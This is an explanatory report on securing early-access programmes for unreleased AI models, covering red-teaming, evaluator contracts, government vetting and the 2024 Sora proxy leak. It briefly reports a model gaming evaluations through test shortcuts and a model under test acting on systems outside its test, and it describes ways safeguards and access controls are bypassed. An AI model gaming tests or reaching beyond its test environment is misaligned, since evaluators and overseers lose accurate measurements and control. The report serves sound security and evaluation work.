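# Security of early-access programmes for unreleased AI models

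## What early access is and what can go wrong

In an early-access programme, the developer of an AI model lets chosen outsiders use it before the public can. These outsiders, all called "testers" here, include specialists who attack the model, research groups that measure its abilities, government institutes, artists and companies. An "unreleased" model is one the public cannot use, even if selected organisations can. Developers of the most capable models now routinely run such programmes. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has used outside testers for its major launches since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). Security matters because an unreleased model is worth stealing, and because testers often receive it before its safeguards are finished.

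### Five kinds of programme

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail or cause harm, in order to find its weaknesses. For expert red-teaming, a developer recruits people who know a field, a language or a method of attack. Over several months before GPT-4o's launch in 2024, more than 100 outside red-teamers from 29 countries tested snapshots of the model from different stages of training, according to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). They found, among other things, that the model's speech mode sometimes imitated the user's own voice. Ahmad and colleagues describe the difficulty of choosing which version to share, since an early snapshot without safeguards shows what the model is capable of but may yield findings that are obsolete by launch, while a near-final version shows what users will meet but leaves less time for changes.

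In third-party assessment, an outside organisation applies its own methods and reaches its own judgement. METR, a research group, measures how much work a model can do without human help; Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue goals of their own; Irregular, a security company, tests hacking ability. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company has given assessors early checkpoints (copies saved during training), some internal test results, versions with fewer safeguards and, in several cases, the model's chain of thought (the working it writes out before an answer). Assessors often have little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had less than a week with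 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some access is arranged more loosely, through open calls. In December 2024 OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for access to its next models to build new tests and controlled demonstrations of dangerous abilities.

Governments test models because they have expertise that developers lack, especially in weapons and national security. UK AISI does this testing in Britain, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does it in the United States. CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, MeriTalk reported. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Under the new agreements, developers may supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security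 testing* (2026).

In creative programmes, by contrast, developers of image, video or music generators give artists early access, partly to learn what working artists do with the tool and partly to show the public what it can make. The artists need only a web page with a prompt box, and they usually get the product much as later customers will see it.

Restricted release to companies is the newest kind of early access and the closest to ordinary business. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic gave about forty firms access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security holes in software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar help. The firms use the model on their own software, so the staff who maintain that software need access.

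### How a request reaches the model

A researcher at an evaluation firm wants to know whether an unreleased model can find the flaw in a piece of software. She types her question into a program on her computer. The program attaches a credential, a password, key or token that proves the request comes from an authorised account, and sends both over the network to an endpoint, the address where the model receives requests. A server there checks the credential and looks up which models the account may use. A filter may screen the question. The developer's machines then run the model, computing an answer from her question and the weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Another filter may screen the answer before it is sent back to her, and the server usually keeps a log of the exchange.

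This is application programming interface (API) access, and the weights never leave the developer's machines. OpenAI (2024) said it offers models as a service because controlling the API lets it enforce its rules. If the researcher had received the weights as a file, the developer could not take them back. She could run the model on her own hardware with no credential, filter or log, and so could anyone she gave the file to.

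Now suppose she asks how to break into a power station's control system. The ordinary version refuses, so she can't tell whether the model could have answered. A version with reduced safeguards lets her find out. The developer may switch off the filters around the model or supply a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI trains to answer any request, even a harmful one. She may reach it with the same credential by changing the model name in her request. A thief who uses that credential gets the same answers, because a valid credential looks the same whoever sends it.

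### What needs protecting

The weights are the most valuable asset, since whoever holds them can use the model indefinitely and alter it. But an intruder with a working login can do harm without copying anything, so use of the model's capabilities is also an asset to protect. The danger is greatest with reduced-safeguard versions. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to help with a cyberattack.

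Testers also hold confidential facts. METR (2026) restricts knowledge of an unreleased model's capabilities, testing schedule and developer to the researchers who work on it, and uses only an animal codename for the model, such as "playful-panda". METR's guidance to staff lists ways that careful people can still leak information. A revealing word in a calendar entry may appear on the screen outside a meeting room. Someone may confirm that METR does not have access to a certain model, which lets the listener work out by elimination which model it does have. Someone might also bet on a public prediction market about a subject they have inside knowledge of. OpenAI's contracts treat both the outputs of unreleased models and the contract terms as confidential. The most damaging facts are probably the testers' own findings, because a working method for bypassing a safeguard is as useful to an attacker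 as to the engineer who has to fix the safeguard.

Early access also carries a risk for testers, whose evaluations depend on questions the model has not seen. If the developer stores those questions and they end up in training data, the next model may score well because it was trained on them. Some testers therefore ask for zero data retention, under which the developer does not keep their prompts or the model's outputs. OpenAI offers this before release on request, if technically feasible, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. Zero data retention also makes misuse harder to detect, because the developer has no stored prompts to search.

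### How access fails

A tester can copy a model's weights, but only if the developer has handed them over or given access to the machines that hold them. Meta's language model LLaMA reached the file-sharing network BitTorrent in 2023 after Meta had distributed it to approved researchers. In 2024, an employee of an early-access customer leaked Miqu, a model from the French company Mistral. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study by the British defence institute RUSI with Google's support, classes the LLaMA case as accidental exposure. That describes Meta's side of the leak, but whoever uploaded the file did so on purpose.

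With API access, outsiders can reach the model through a tester's connection. A tester can lend a password to a friend, or put up a public web page that forwards strangers' requests under the tester's own credential, as a group of artists did with OpenAI's video generator Sora in November 2024. Thieves can also steal a tester's credential. Hurel and colleagues give an example of such theft from business software. In August 2025 attackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, a sales chatbot, and used them to take large volumes of data from companies that had connected it to their customer records. Testers can also tell others about the model, and developers can leak information about it themselves. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a default setting in Anthropic's publishing system left nearly 3,000 internal documents open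 to anyone, including drafts about Mythos.

Some intruders gain access without going through a tester. Developers hire contractors to help build and check models, and these contractors use the models through a "vendor environment". A private online group reportedly got into Mythos Preview through one in April 2026.

Other attackers copy the model's behaviour from its outputs, without breaking in. This is called distillation: they send the model a very large number of prompts, collect the answers and train a second model to reproduce them. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models through the ordinary API. Some testers also receive log-probabilities, the scores a model assigns to each possible next word, and researchers have shown that these can be used to work out internal details such as the model's size.

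In the remaining case, the model under test acts on systems outside the test, and nobody takes anything. According to OpenAI (2026), this happened during hacking evaluations at UK AISI in July 2026 and came to light at Irregular the same month. Irregular says the breaches involving four developers' models were one issue, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

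Most of these failures get worse if access outlasts the work, leaving open an account that nobody watches, or if a tester has permission to change the model's weights and could therefore tamper with the model as well as use it.

### Motives

The same kind of leak can have very different causes, and which precautions help depends largely on the cause. The Sora artists were protesting against how OpenAI had treated them. Protesters want publicity, so the developer finds out quickly, but a contract does little to stop someone who has already accepted the consequences of breaking it. The group that reached Mythos Preview was curious, according to its own source, who said its members wanted to play with new models, Landymore reports in *Rogue Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Dangerous New Mythos AI*. People acting out of curiosity keep quiet because they would lose access if discovered. Careless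 people have no motive to deter, so good default settings do more than warnings to prevent their leaks.

A rival that distils a model does so for commercial gain, which could also tempt a tester who knows a launch date. Contracts have some force here, at least against a company with assets and a reputation. Espionage is the hardest motive to judge. Hurel and colleagues name state-sponsored groups among the likely actors for almost every deliberate attack they describe, but their clearest case is of an insider, a former Google employee whom American prosecutors charged with economic espionage over the design of the company's AI data centres. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of their threats are hypothetical and that many of their examples come from outside third-party testing. The best-known early-access leaks look like the work of protesters, enthusiasts and careless people, but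 this record surely undercounts espionage because competent spies don't reveal what they have taken.

### Why the risk cannot simply be removed

Testers need broad access to find problems, but each additional person or permission creates another way for information to leak. UK AISI's 2025 testing of OpenAI's protections against biological misuse illustrates both the benefit and the risk. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute received prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policy guidance and the chain of thought of the models that monitor users, and OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI notes that real attackers would have none of these advantages, but a leak from the project would have provided them.

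The risk of a leak depends on how many people have access as well as how deep their access is. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were 1 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the risk would be about 10 per cent with ten people and about 63 per cent with a hundred. Real testers are not independent. If a hundred people use one contractor's login system, one mistake there exposes them all. Adding testers also increases the benefit, but probably more slowly than the risk, unless a new tester brings a language or speciality that the others lack.

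Researchers disagree about how much of this risk good practice can remove. Charnock and colleagues think developers can likely manage it with methods from other industries: accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to the task, staff screening, and APIs that let an evaluator study parts of a model's internals without receiving the weights. They add that companies already undergo assessments that no law requires, so the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks. That inference is weak. Voluntary assessments show that developers find today's mostly shallow access worthwhile, but they are little evidence about the deeper access that Charnock and colleagues recommend. The paper also dates from January 2026, before the Mythos intrusion and the summer's testing incidents. Hurel and colleagues are more cautious. They rate permission to change a model's internals as the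 riskiest form of access, and they find some risk even in plain question-and-answer use, because it is enough for distillation.

Charnock and colleagues make a stronger case that refusing outsiders altogether also has drawbacks. Without access before release, outside evaluators can test only the commercial product. Its safeguards may hide what the model can do, and its usage limits may leave evaluators with too few results to draw conclusions. If they find a dangerous ability, the public will already have the model.

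## Choosing testers and agreeing terms

When a developer chooses outside testers, it makes sense to start with the question it wants answered, because that determines which version of the model the testers need, what they must know and sometimes whether they need the model at all.

### Matching testers to the question

To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, testers need a version with reduced safeguards and the skill to get its best work out of it. Much of that skill goes into the "harness", the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of its progress and lets it try again after a mistake. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites hacking tests at UK AISI in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59 per cent.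 Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens. A tester with less money or a cruder harness would have underestimated the danger.

Testing safeguards requires a different arrangement, with the safeguards switched on and enough time for a determined attack. Comparing models requires the same tasks and scoring for each, which favours an organisation that already has a test suite. Testers must also be able to spot a false result. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

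For biological risks, subject knowledge matters more than experience of testing AI. Before launching ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel of experts to try their own scenarios on a helpful-only model and to score how much it would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. Such experts can tell whether a laboratory procedure would work, though they may be poor judges of what a beginner finds hard. The choice of experts also mattered for security, because each had access to that model.

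Outsiders can help answer some questions without using the model. Anyone can download the weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss, so before releasing it the company trained it further to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations outside the big developers have the equipment to repeat such an experiment. OpenAI instead spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside assessors. It changed the experiment in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting the rest. Such reviewers could still leak documents, but they can't misuse the model because they have no access to it. However, their conclusions depend on the developer's records.

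Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI's staff usually decide which risks to examine before recruiting red-teamers who know those fields. In its December 2024 call, *Early access for safety testing*, OpenAI let applicants propose their own questions, though it encouraged them to demonstrate only harms that widely used models and tools could not already produce. Applications closed on 10 January 2025, and OpenAI said the programme would not replace its formal testing or red-teaming. An open call can bring in people and ideas that the developer would not have found. But the developer knows less about these applicants than about its regular assessors, and an applicant who wants to demonstrate a dangerous ability is asking for the same access that a malicious applicant would want.

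### Checking identity and interests

A developer usually vets the organisation first, but it still has to decide which of the organisation's employees get access. Google's Fairwind programme gives security teams restricted access to its models. Google vets each organisation, limits access to approved teams and forbids partners to resell or share it, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. The developer needs to confirm each person's name, employer and reason for needing the model, and may also need to know their nationality. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from two Anthropic models. A programme that had never recorded nationality would have had to shut everyone out to comply.

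Conflicts of interest can threaten either secrecy or honesty. An employee of a rival may pass on what she learns, so the developer should exclude her or give her only material that would not help her employer. A consultant who hopes for another contract may soften what he reports. Excluding him would do little good if his replacement had the same hope, so it makes more sense to publish who paid him and have someone else check his work. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that early access can also give a red-teamer a head start over competitors in business or research.

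Strict rules on conflicts of interest quickly shrink the pool of testers, because many of the people who understand these models have worked for the companies that make them. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, gave up his Anthropic shares to lead CAISI, the American government's testing centre, in 2026, but the administration pushed him out after four days. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* cites a *Washington Post* report that White House officials had been concerned about his ties to Anthropic. Some concern was reasonable, since giving up shares removes a financial interest but not friendships or opinions. But the administration was also in an open dispute with Anthropic, so it is hard to tell how much of the decision was about conflicts of interest and how much was politics.

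### How many people to admit

Suppose a developer admits fifty companies and each gives access to sixty employees, for a total of 3,000 people. If each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a leak during the programme, independently of everyone else, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95 per cent. If each company gives access to only five employees, the total is 250 people and the chance falls to about 22 per cent.

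The 0.1 per cent rate is assumed, so neither result is a forecast, but the comparison is still useful. If better vetting halved the rate, the chance of a leak from 3,000 people would fall only to 78 per cent. To reduce it to 22 per cent without removing anyone, the developer would need a rate of one leaker in 12,000 people. Background checks are unlikely to achieve that, but the developer can easily ask each company to name five people instead of sixty.

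The independence assumption leaves out shared weaknesses such as a common login system. If all 250 people use a login system with a 5 per cent chance of failing, the overall risk rises from 22 to 26 per cent, and reducing headcount cannot bring it below 5 per cent. People's behaviour also depends on the group they are in. An employee who sees colleagues sharing a password will probably share it too, and someone in a group of 3,000 may think that nobody could trace a leak to them.

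The calculation also assumes that everyone is equally likely to leak. Ten people with a 10 per cent chance each would cause at least one leak about 65 per cent of the time, so a short list offers little protection if the wrong people are on it. The formula treats a leaked screenshot the same as a stolen credential for a reduced-safeguard version. The group with the most dangerous access should therefore have a separate, lower cap.

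### What testers sign

OpenAI published parts of its contracts with outside assessors in November 2025. Assessors sign a non-disclosure agreement. By default, OpenAI gives them models that it intends to release. When an evaluation needs helpful-only versions or non-public information, OpenAI provides them under stricter security. It offers to pay all its assessors, either in money or by covering the cost of using the model, though some decline. Payment never depends on the results.

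Anthropic has used a different incentive for people who attack its safeguards. In *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* (2024), the company offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. A bounty pays researchers for finding flaws, so it avoids the problem of rewarding them for favourable results. However, a researcher who searches carefully and finds nothing earns nothing, so a bounty is better suited to finding flaws than to producing a balanced assessment.

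The publication terms in OpenAI's contracts are more restrictive. An assessor may use its own work for research, teaching and academic publication if the use is non-commercial, reveals no confidential information and has OpenAI's prior written approval. The outputs of unreleased models stay confidential, and a model counts as unreleased if the public still cannot use it on the proposed publication date. Another published clause exempts non-commercial research on the publicly released version. The exemption does not cover results from a helpful-only version or an abandoned snapshot, even after the launch.

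Confidentiality under that clause lapses after two years, except for trade secrets. An assessor may also disclose what a law or court requires, provided it tries to limit the disclosure and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. These terms suit a report on the launched product fairly well, but are much less helpful to an assessor whose most important finding concerns what the model could do before OpenAI added the safeguards.

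### What a confidentiality agreement can do

A confidentiality agreement deters people who have something to lose. An evaluation firm that leaks could face a lawsuit and would probably never receive another model. If a leak does happen, the developer can use the agreement to ask a court for compensation or for an order to stop further disclosure. The agreement also helps the developer rely on trade-secret law, since American law protects a secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it. And it makes clear to honest testers what they may discuss, which prevents some accidental leaks.

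A signed confidentiality agreement does not stop a tester from photographing a screen or copying a file. The developer can go to court only after it has discovered the leak and identified the person responsible. By then strangers may have copies, and a court can't undo the disclosure. The agreement also doesn't bind a thief who steals a tester's credential. Compensation is worth little if the leaker is a student with no money and the developer has lost a month's lead over a competitor.

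An agreement improves security more when it sets specific duties. OpenAI's contract requires assessors to take all actions "reasonably necessary" to protect confidential information, including procedures against unauthorised use. That phrase is too broad to settle whether two members of a four-person research group may share an account. A developer could require one account per person, forbid use on personal computers and set a deadline for reporting a lost credential. Testers would then know what to do, and the developer could check compliance with some of these rules before a leak occurred.

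### Independence and the safe-harbour proposal

The objection to such terms is that the company being assessed controls the assessment. The developer chooses the testers, the version they see and how long they have, and it often pays them. OpenAI also approves what its testers publish. Assessors write their reports knowing that if they criticise the company too harshly, they may not receive the next model. The artists who leaked Sora also complained about their terms.

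OpenAI replies that it reviews drafts to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. It points to reports that METR, Apollo Research and Irregular published after such reviews, and to its rule that pay never depends on results. The reports show that assessors can get approval, but outsiders cannot see what anyone removed or decided not to submit. The published contract clause also gives OpenAI more power than the company describes. It requires written approval, does not limit the grounds for refusal to confidentiality and accuracy, and sets no deadline for an answer. The rule on pay is sound, but assessors can still depend on OpenAI for future work.

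Developers do have a good reason to see drafts, because an outside author may not realise which detail gives away a bypass that engineers have yet to fix. This justifies delaying publication and removing specific passages, but not an unlimited veto over an assessor's conclusions. A contract could let the developer cut confidential details within a fixed period while leaving the judgement to the assessor. Google's technical report *Gemini 1.5* (2024) describes an arrangement closer to this, in which outside groups designed their own tests and wrote their reports independently, with Google DeepMind's staff available to discuss methods and findings.

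*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes protections for researchers who work without a developer's invitation. Developers' terms of service forbid much of the work that safety research requires, such as trying to get past a filter, and researchers who do it risk losing their accounts or being sued. Longpre and colleagues want developers to promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows accepted rules for disclosing flaws. They also want developers to protect researchers' accounts from suspension, with universities or other independent bodies vetting who qualifies. They consider companies' own access programmes a poor substitute, partly because those programmes are not independent of corporate interests.

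The account protection is the harder promise to keep. A researcher testing a filter sends the same prompts as a criminal trying to get past it, so a developer that exempts researchers from suspension must trust whoever vets them. In its November 2025 post, OpenAI defends its terms for invited assessors but does not offer safe harbour to anyone else. The proposal would do little directly for unreleased models, because it would not give anyone early access or override a confidentiality agreement that a tester had already signed. But if other researchers could safely look for the same problems after launch, invited assessors would find it harder to stay silent about them, and developers would gain less from silencing the assessors.

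### When the government helps to choose

In 2026 the US government began to influence which companies received new models. Tom's Hardware reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 model assessments by May, although it had no permanent basis in law. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which set out a broader scheme.

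Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, uses classified tests to decide which models have hacking abilities strong enough to make them "covered frontier models". Developers of these models may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order counts the 30 days back from this restricted release, although press reports often describe them as a review before public release. The order also states that it must not be read as creating a compulsory licence. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warns that companies could come to feel obliged to follow such voluntary arrangements.

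Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* notes that the order does not define a trusted partner. The order does give the purpose, which is to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, and elsewhere it mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that should get better defensive tools. Vetting such organisations is difficult because a small hospital may badly need help finding flaws in its software and, for the same reason, be unable to protect a credential for a powerful hacking model.

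The administration acted before the framework was ready. On 26 June OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, its newest model, would initially go only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. The group consisted of roughly 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). That report, from the Associated Press, describes the administration as having approved the customers. OpenAI's own statement, which Combs quotes, refers only to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which leaves open whether officials could reject any of them. It is also unclear how many people would need vetting. Twenty companies with five users each would have 100, but twenty large companies could easily have thousands.

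OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default and that it expected to offer the model more widely within weeks. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports an objection from Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that officials were deciding "company by company" without a law, a process or oversight. Her complaint concerns fairness, but secret criteria are also bad for security, because a developer that does not know what officials checked cannot tell which checks it still has to make. For example, officials may have confirmed that a company runs a power grid without asking how it stores its passwords.

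*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter told CNBC in July that the White House would decide which companies and organisations got the most advanced models. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. According to Income Magazine's *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele*, the official added that testing was voluntary and that companies decided when and how widely to release a model. Both accounts may be true. A company can be legally free to choose its customers and still hesitate to include one that officials dislike, particularly after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

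Companies that wanted to join had little information about the programme. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that membership of the trusted-partner programme is highly sought after in corporate America, and that people outside the administration are confused about how it works. According to people familiar with the plans, cited in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, officials completed the framework by the 1 August deadline, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing on 4 August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House had still not published the framework on 10 September. By then a coalition from the left and right was calling for publication. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports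 that the administration had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview.

On 30 September, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to security teams in its Fairwind programme, which has its own vetting, and said that it was also taking part in the government's voluntary process for access before release, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. On 13 October it opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). The restricted stage lasted about two weeks, which is long enough for security teams to begin repairing their software but leaves little time to investigate hundreds of individual users before general release.

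The scheme was still voluntary in November, when members of Trump's AI task force discussed testing under the June order, according to Bloomberg's account in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. On 3 December the task force met companies that had signed a separate accord on AI safety. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Neither account gives criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

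## Giving artists access: the Sora leak

In February 2024 OpenAI announced Sora, a model that turns a written description into a short video, but did not put it on sale. Over the next nine months the company gave early access to more than 300 people in over 60 countries, who sent it more than 500,000 requests, according to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024). These testers were mainly artists, designers and filmmakers. On 26 November a group of them opened Sora to anyone with a web browser. OpenAI was relying on hundreds of individuals to protect the model, and some had come to resent the programme.

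### How the page worked

Jake Elwes, an artist who has worked with AI for nearly a decade, joined in October 2024. Participants could enter a film in a competition, and OpenAI would use the winning projects to showcase Sora. Elwes decided to open up access to the model instead, and organised a protest with an anonymous activist. Tech.co's *Artists Leak OpenAI Sora Model in Protest at “Unpaid Labor”* (2024) puts their group at around 20 people. The group published a page on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and run small web applications.

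The page was a proxy between visitors and OpenAI's service. When a visitor typed a description of a scene, the page's software attached a tester's token and sent the request to the Sora API. OpenAI's servers accepted the token and returned a video. The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) reports that the developer Tibor Blaho examined the page's code and found that it called the API directly with fixed authentication data.

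It is unclear how many credentials the group used. Elwes mentions a single early-access key, while TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s Sora video generator appears to have leaked* refers to the group's "authentication tokens". Visitors to the page probably never saw the credentials. PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Generator is Leaked Online by Angry Artists* (2024) reproduces a post by someone who tried to duplicate the page and could not get the copy to work, as one would expect if the group had stored the token separately from the page's public code.

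Visitors could make clips of up to ten seconds in full high definition. *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (Elwes, 2024) reports that they had made 217 videos by the time access ended, about three hours after the page opened. Many more people were in the queue. TechCrunch found that the page had stopped working by 12:01 p.m. Eastern time.

Reporters could not tell at first whether OpenAI or Hugging Face had intervened. OpenAI then confirmed that it had "temporarily paused user access" while it investigated (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, *Fortune*). The pause applied to all the artists in the programme, so roughly 300 people lost access because of what about 20 had done. OpenAI did not explain why it cut off everyone. It may not have known at first whose credentials the group was using, or may have feared that other artists would put up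 their own pages.

### What leaked

The artists shared access to a model that was still running on OpenAI's machines, although The Decoder's headline said they had leaked the "Sora video model" and Artnet News reported that they had leaked its code. Goldman noted on the day that a leak of the code and weights would have been far more damaging. About a month later, the profile of the group's Hugging Face account, *PR Puppets*, listed one web application and no public models or datasets. The strongest evidence that the group did not post the weights is the shutdown itself, because people who had downloaded them could have gone on making videos whatever OpenAI did to its accounts.

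The page's code revealed that Sora came in several versions, including a "turbo" variant, and had preset visual styles. Competitors might have found this mildly useful, though not for long. OpenAI released Sora to the public on 9 December, thirteen days after the protest, and demand was so high that it temporarily stopped creating accounts, according to ABC News' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people*.

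Elwes says that the protest "wasn't a hack or a leak". It was not a hack, because the group used credentials that OpenAI had issued. But strangers used an unreleased model without OpenAI's permission, which from the developer's point of view is a leak even if nobody copies a file.

### The artists' complaints and OpenAI's reply

In an open letter on the same page, *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues complained that hundreds of artists were finding bugs and giving feedback without pay for a company worth $150 billion. A few artists, chosen by competition, would have their films screened, which the group considered poor compensation for the publicity OpenAI would gain. Artists also needed OpenAI's approval before sharing any output. The group accused OpenAI of "art washing", or using artists to persuade the world that Sora was good for art. The group said it did not object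 to AI as an artistic tool, and recommended open-source video generators that artists could run themselves.

OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and carried no obligation to use Sora or give feedback. It said the artists had shaped the model's features and safeguards, and that it would keep supporting them with free access, grants and events. According to the spokesperson, the artists' only duties were to use Sora responsibly and not share confidential details during development. TechCrunch noted that the company did not define responsible use or say which details were confidential.

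The complaint about unpaid work has some support in OpenAI's publications. *Sora* (2024), a post OpenAI published that March, presented praise from early users such as the director Paul Trillo. The system card describes how artists' feedback changed the product, and says that data from the artists' programme helped OpenAI build its safety evaluations. So the company was getting research and publicity from the programme, whether or not any particular artist had a duty to provide them. The fact that artists took part voluntarily doesn't show that the exchange was fair.

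Many people would still have accepted the exchange. Tim Boucher (2024), a commentator outside the programme, asked why the protesters had signed up when software companies routinely rely on unpaid users and the invitations to artists were obviously meant partly for publicity. He also thought companies should listen to artists and find ways to pay them.

An artist inside the programme disagreed with the protest more sharply. Writing in Domus' *We tested Sora, the AI that creates videos with ChatGPT* (2024), he called OpenAI's terms "more than fair". He had free use of the tool, an advantage over other professionals, and travel and exhibitions at OpenAI's expense. He thought the competition prizes of around $1,500 were low, but he had chosen to enter. He also pointed out that the protesters had enjoyed the same benefits for months and had left only a few weeks before the release. (That can't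 be true of Elwes, who had joined the month before.)

The Domus article says its author was free to publish what he made as long as he respected intellectual property, whereas the letter says OpenAI had to approve everything. The two artists may have had different terms, or approval may have been so routine that one of them barely noticed it. OpenAI's statement did not address the letter's claim. A developer could avoid such disputes by publishing its standard terms for artists, as OpenAI did a year later with parts of its contracts for outside assessors.

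It is hard to know how many participants sided with the group. Twenty out of 300 is less than 7 per cent, but others may have agreed and kept quiet. André Allen Anjos, another participant, said the protest did not reflect most artists' views, according to a *Washington Post* report relayed in Engadget's *OpenAI suspends access to Sora video generation tool after artists protest*. Quartz counted more than 630 signatures on the letter by the next morning, but the group had invited anyone who agreed with it to sign, so the count is weak evidence of opinion within the programme. Elwes acknowledges a backlash from other artists.

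### How creative programmes differ from security testing

An evaluation firm usually has someone responsible for security, who can issue laptops, set password rules and remove an employee's access. A freelance artist works on a personal computer without that support. With 300 artists, the developer has to deal with 300 separate setups and has no employer to contact when something goes wrong, so it has to build most of the protection into its own service.

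Artists also make their work to be seen. A security tester can do a good job while keeping every output secret, but an artist who can't show a film has gained little from making it. A total ban on sharing is therefore impractical, any approval process causes friction, and a creative programme that suppresses most of its output defeats its own purpose. OpenAI still had reasons to check the videos, because a convincing clip of a real politician, for example, could mislead people before the company had finished its safeguards.

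The developer's interest in publicity is another difficulty. A security tester who reports a flaw tells the developer what it wanted to know, but an artist who publicly calls a video tool dull or bad for filmmakers takes away some of the benefit the developer hoped for. Artists can reasonably suspect that the developer wants endorsement more than criticism. The protesters said they had been promised a role as "early testers, red teamers and creative partners", a confusing mixture of jobs. OpenAI's system card describes a separate group of red-teamers, from nine countries, who tested the safeguards. An artist who expects to be a critic and finds that the main activity is a film competition has some reason to feel misled.

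Threats of exclusion also deter some individuals more than others. Elwes was able to break with a large technology company and acknowledges that as a privilege. The protesters knew they were giving up access to Sora and any future OpenAI programme. The artist who wrote for Domus said he was not in a position to join such a boycott, because open-source tools required hardware and skills that many artists lack.

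Creative programmes are safer than red-teaming programmes because artists can usually work with the safeguards on. Elwes complained that Sora was "safety taped", and visitors to the page probably met the same filters as the artists, since their requests went to the same service. Early in 2024, however, red-teamers had tested a version of Sora without the safeguards planned for the finished product. If one of them had connected that version to a public page, strangers could have spent three hours making sexual or deceptive videos. Artists' credentials should therefore never work on a version with reduced safeguards.

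### What could have stopped the page

Credentials tied to individual people would not have stopped the leak, because the requests arrived with valid tokens and the page would have worked the same way if each token had carried its owner's name. With such tokens, however, OpenAI would have known whom to cut off. If the company was confident that it had found all the tokens involved, it could have left the other artists' access alone.

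Tying the credential to an application as well would have given more protection. If Sora had accepted requests only from OpenAI's own website, opened on a computer that the artist had registered, OpenAI could have refused requests from the Hugging Face page, which ran on someone else's server, even though they carried a genuine token. A label identifying the application would not be enough, because the proxy could copy it. One stronger check is to keep a secret key inside the artist's computer and require the computer to use it to produce a new response for each session.

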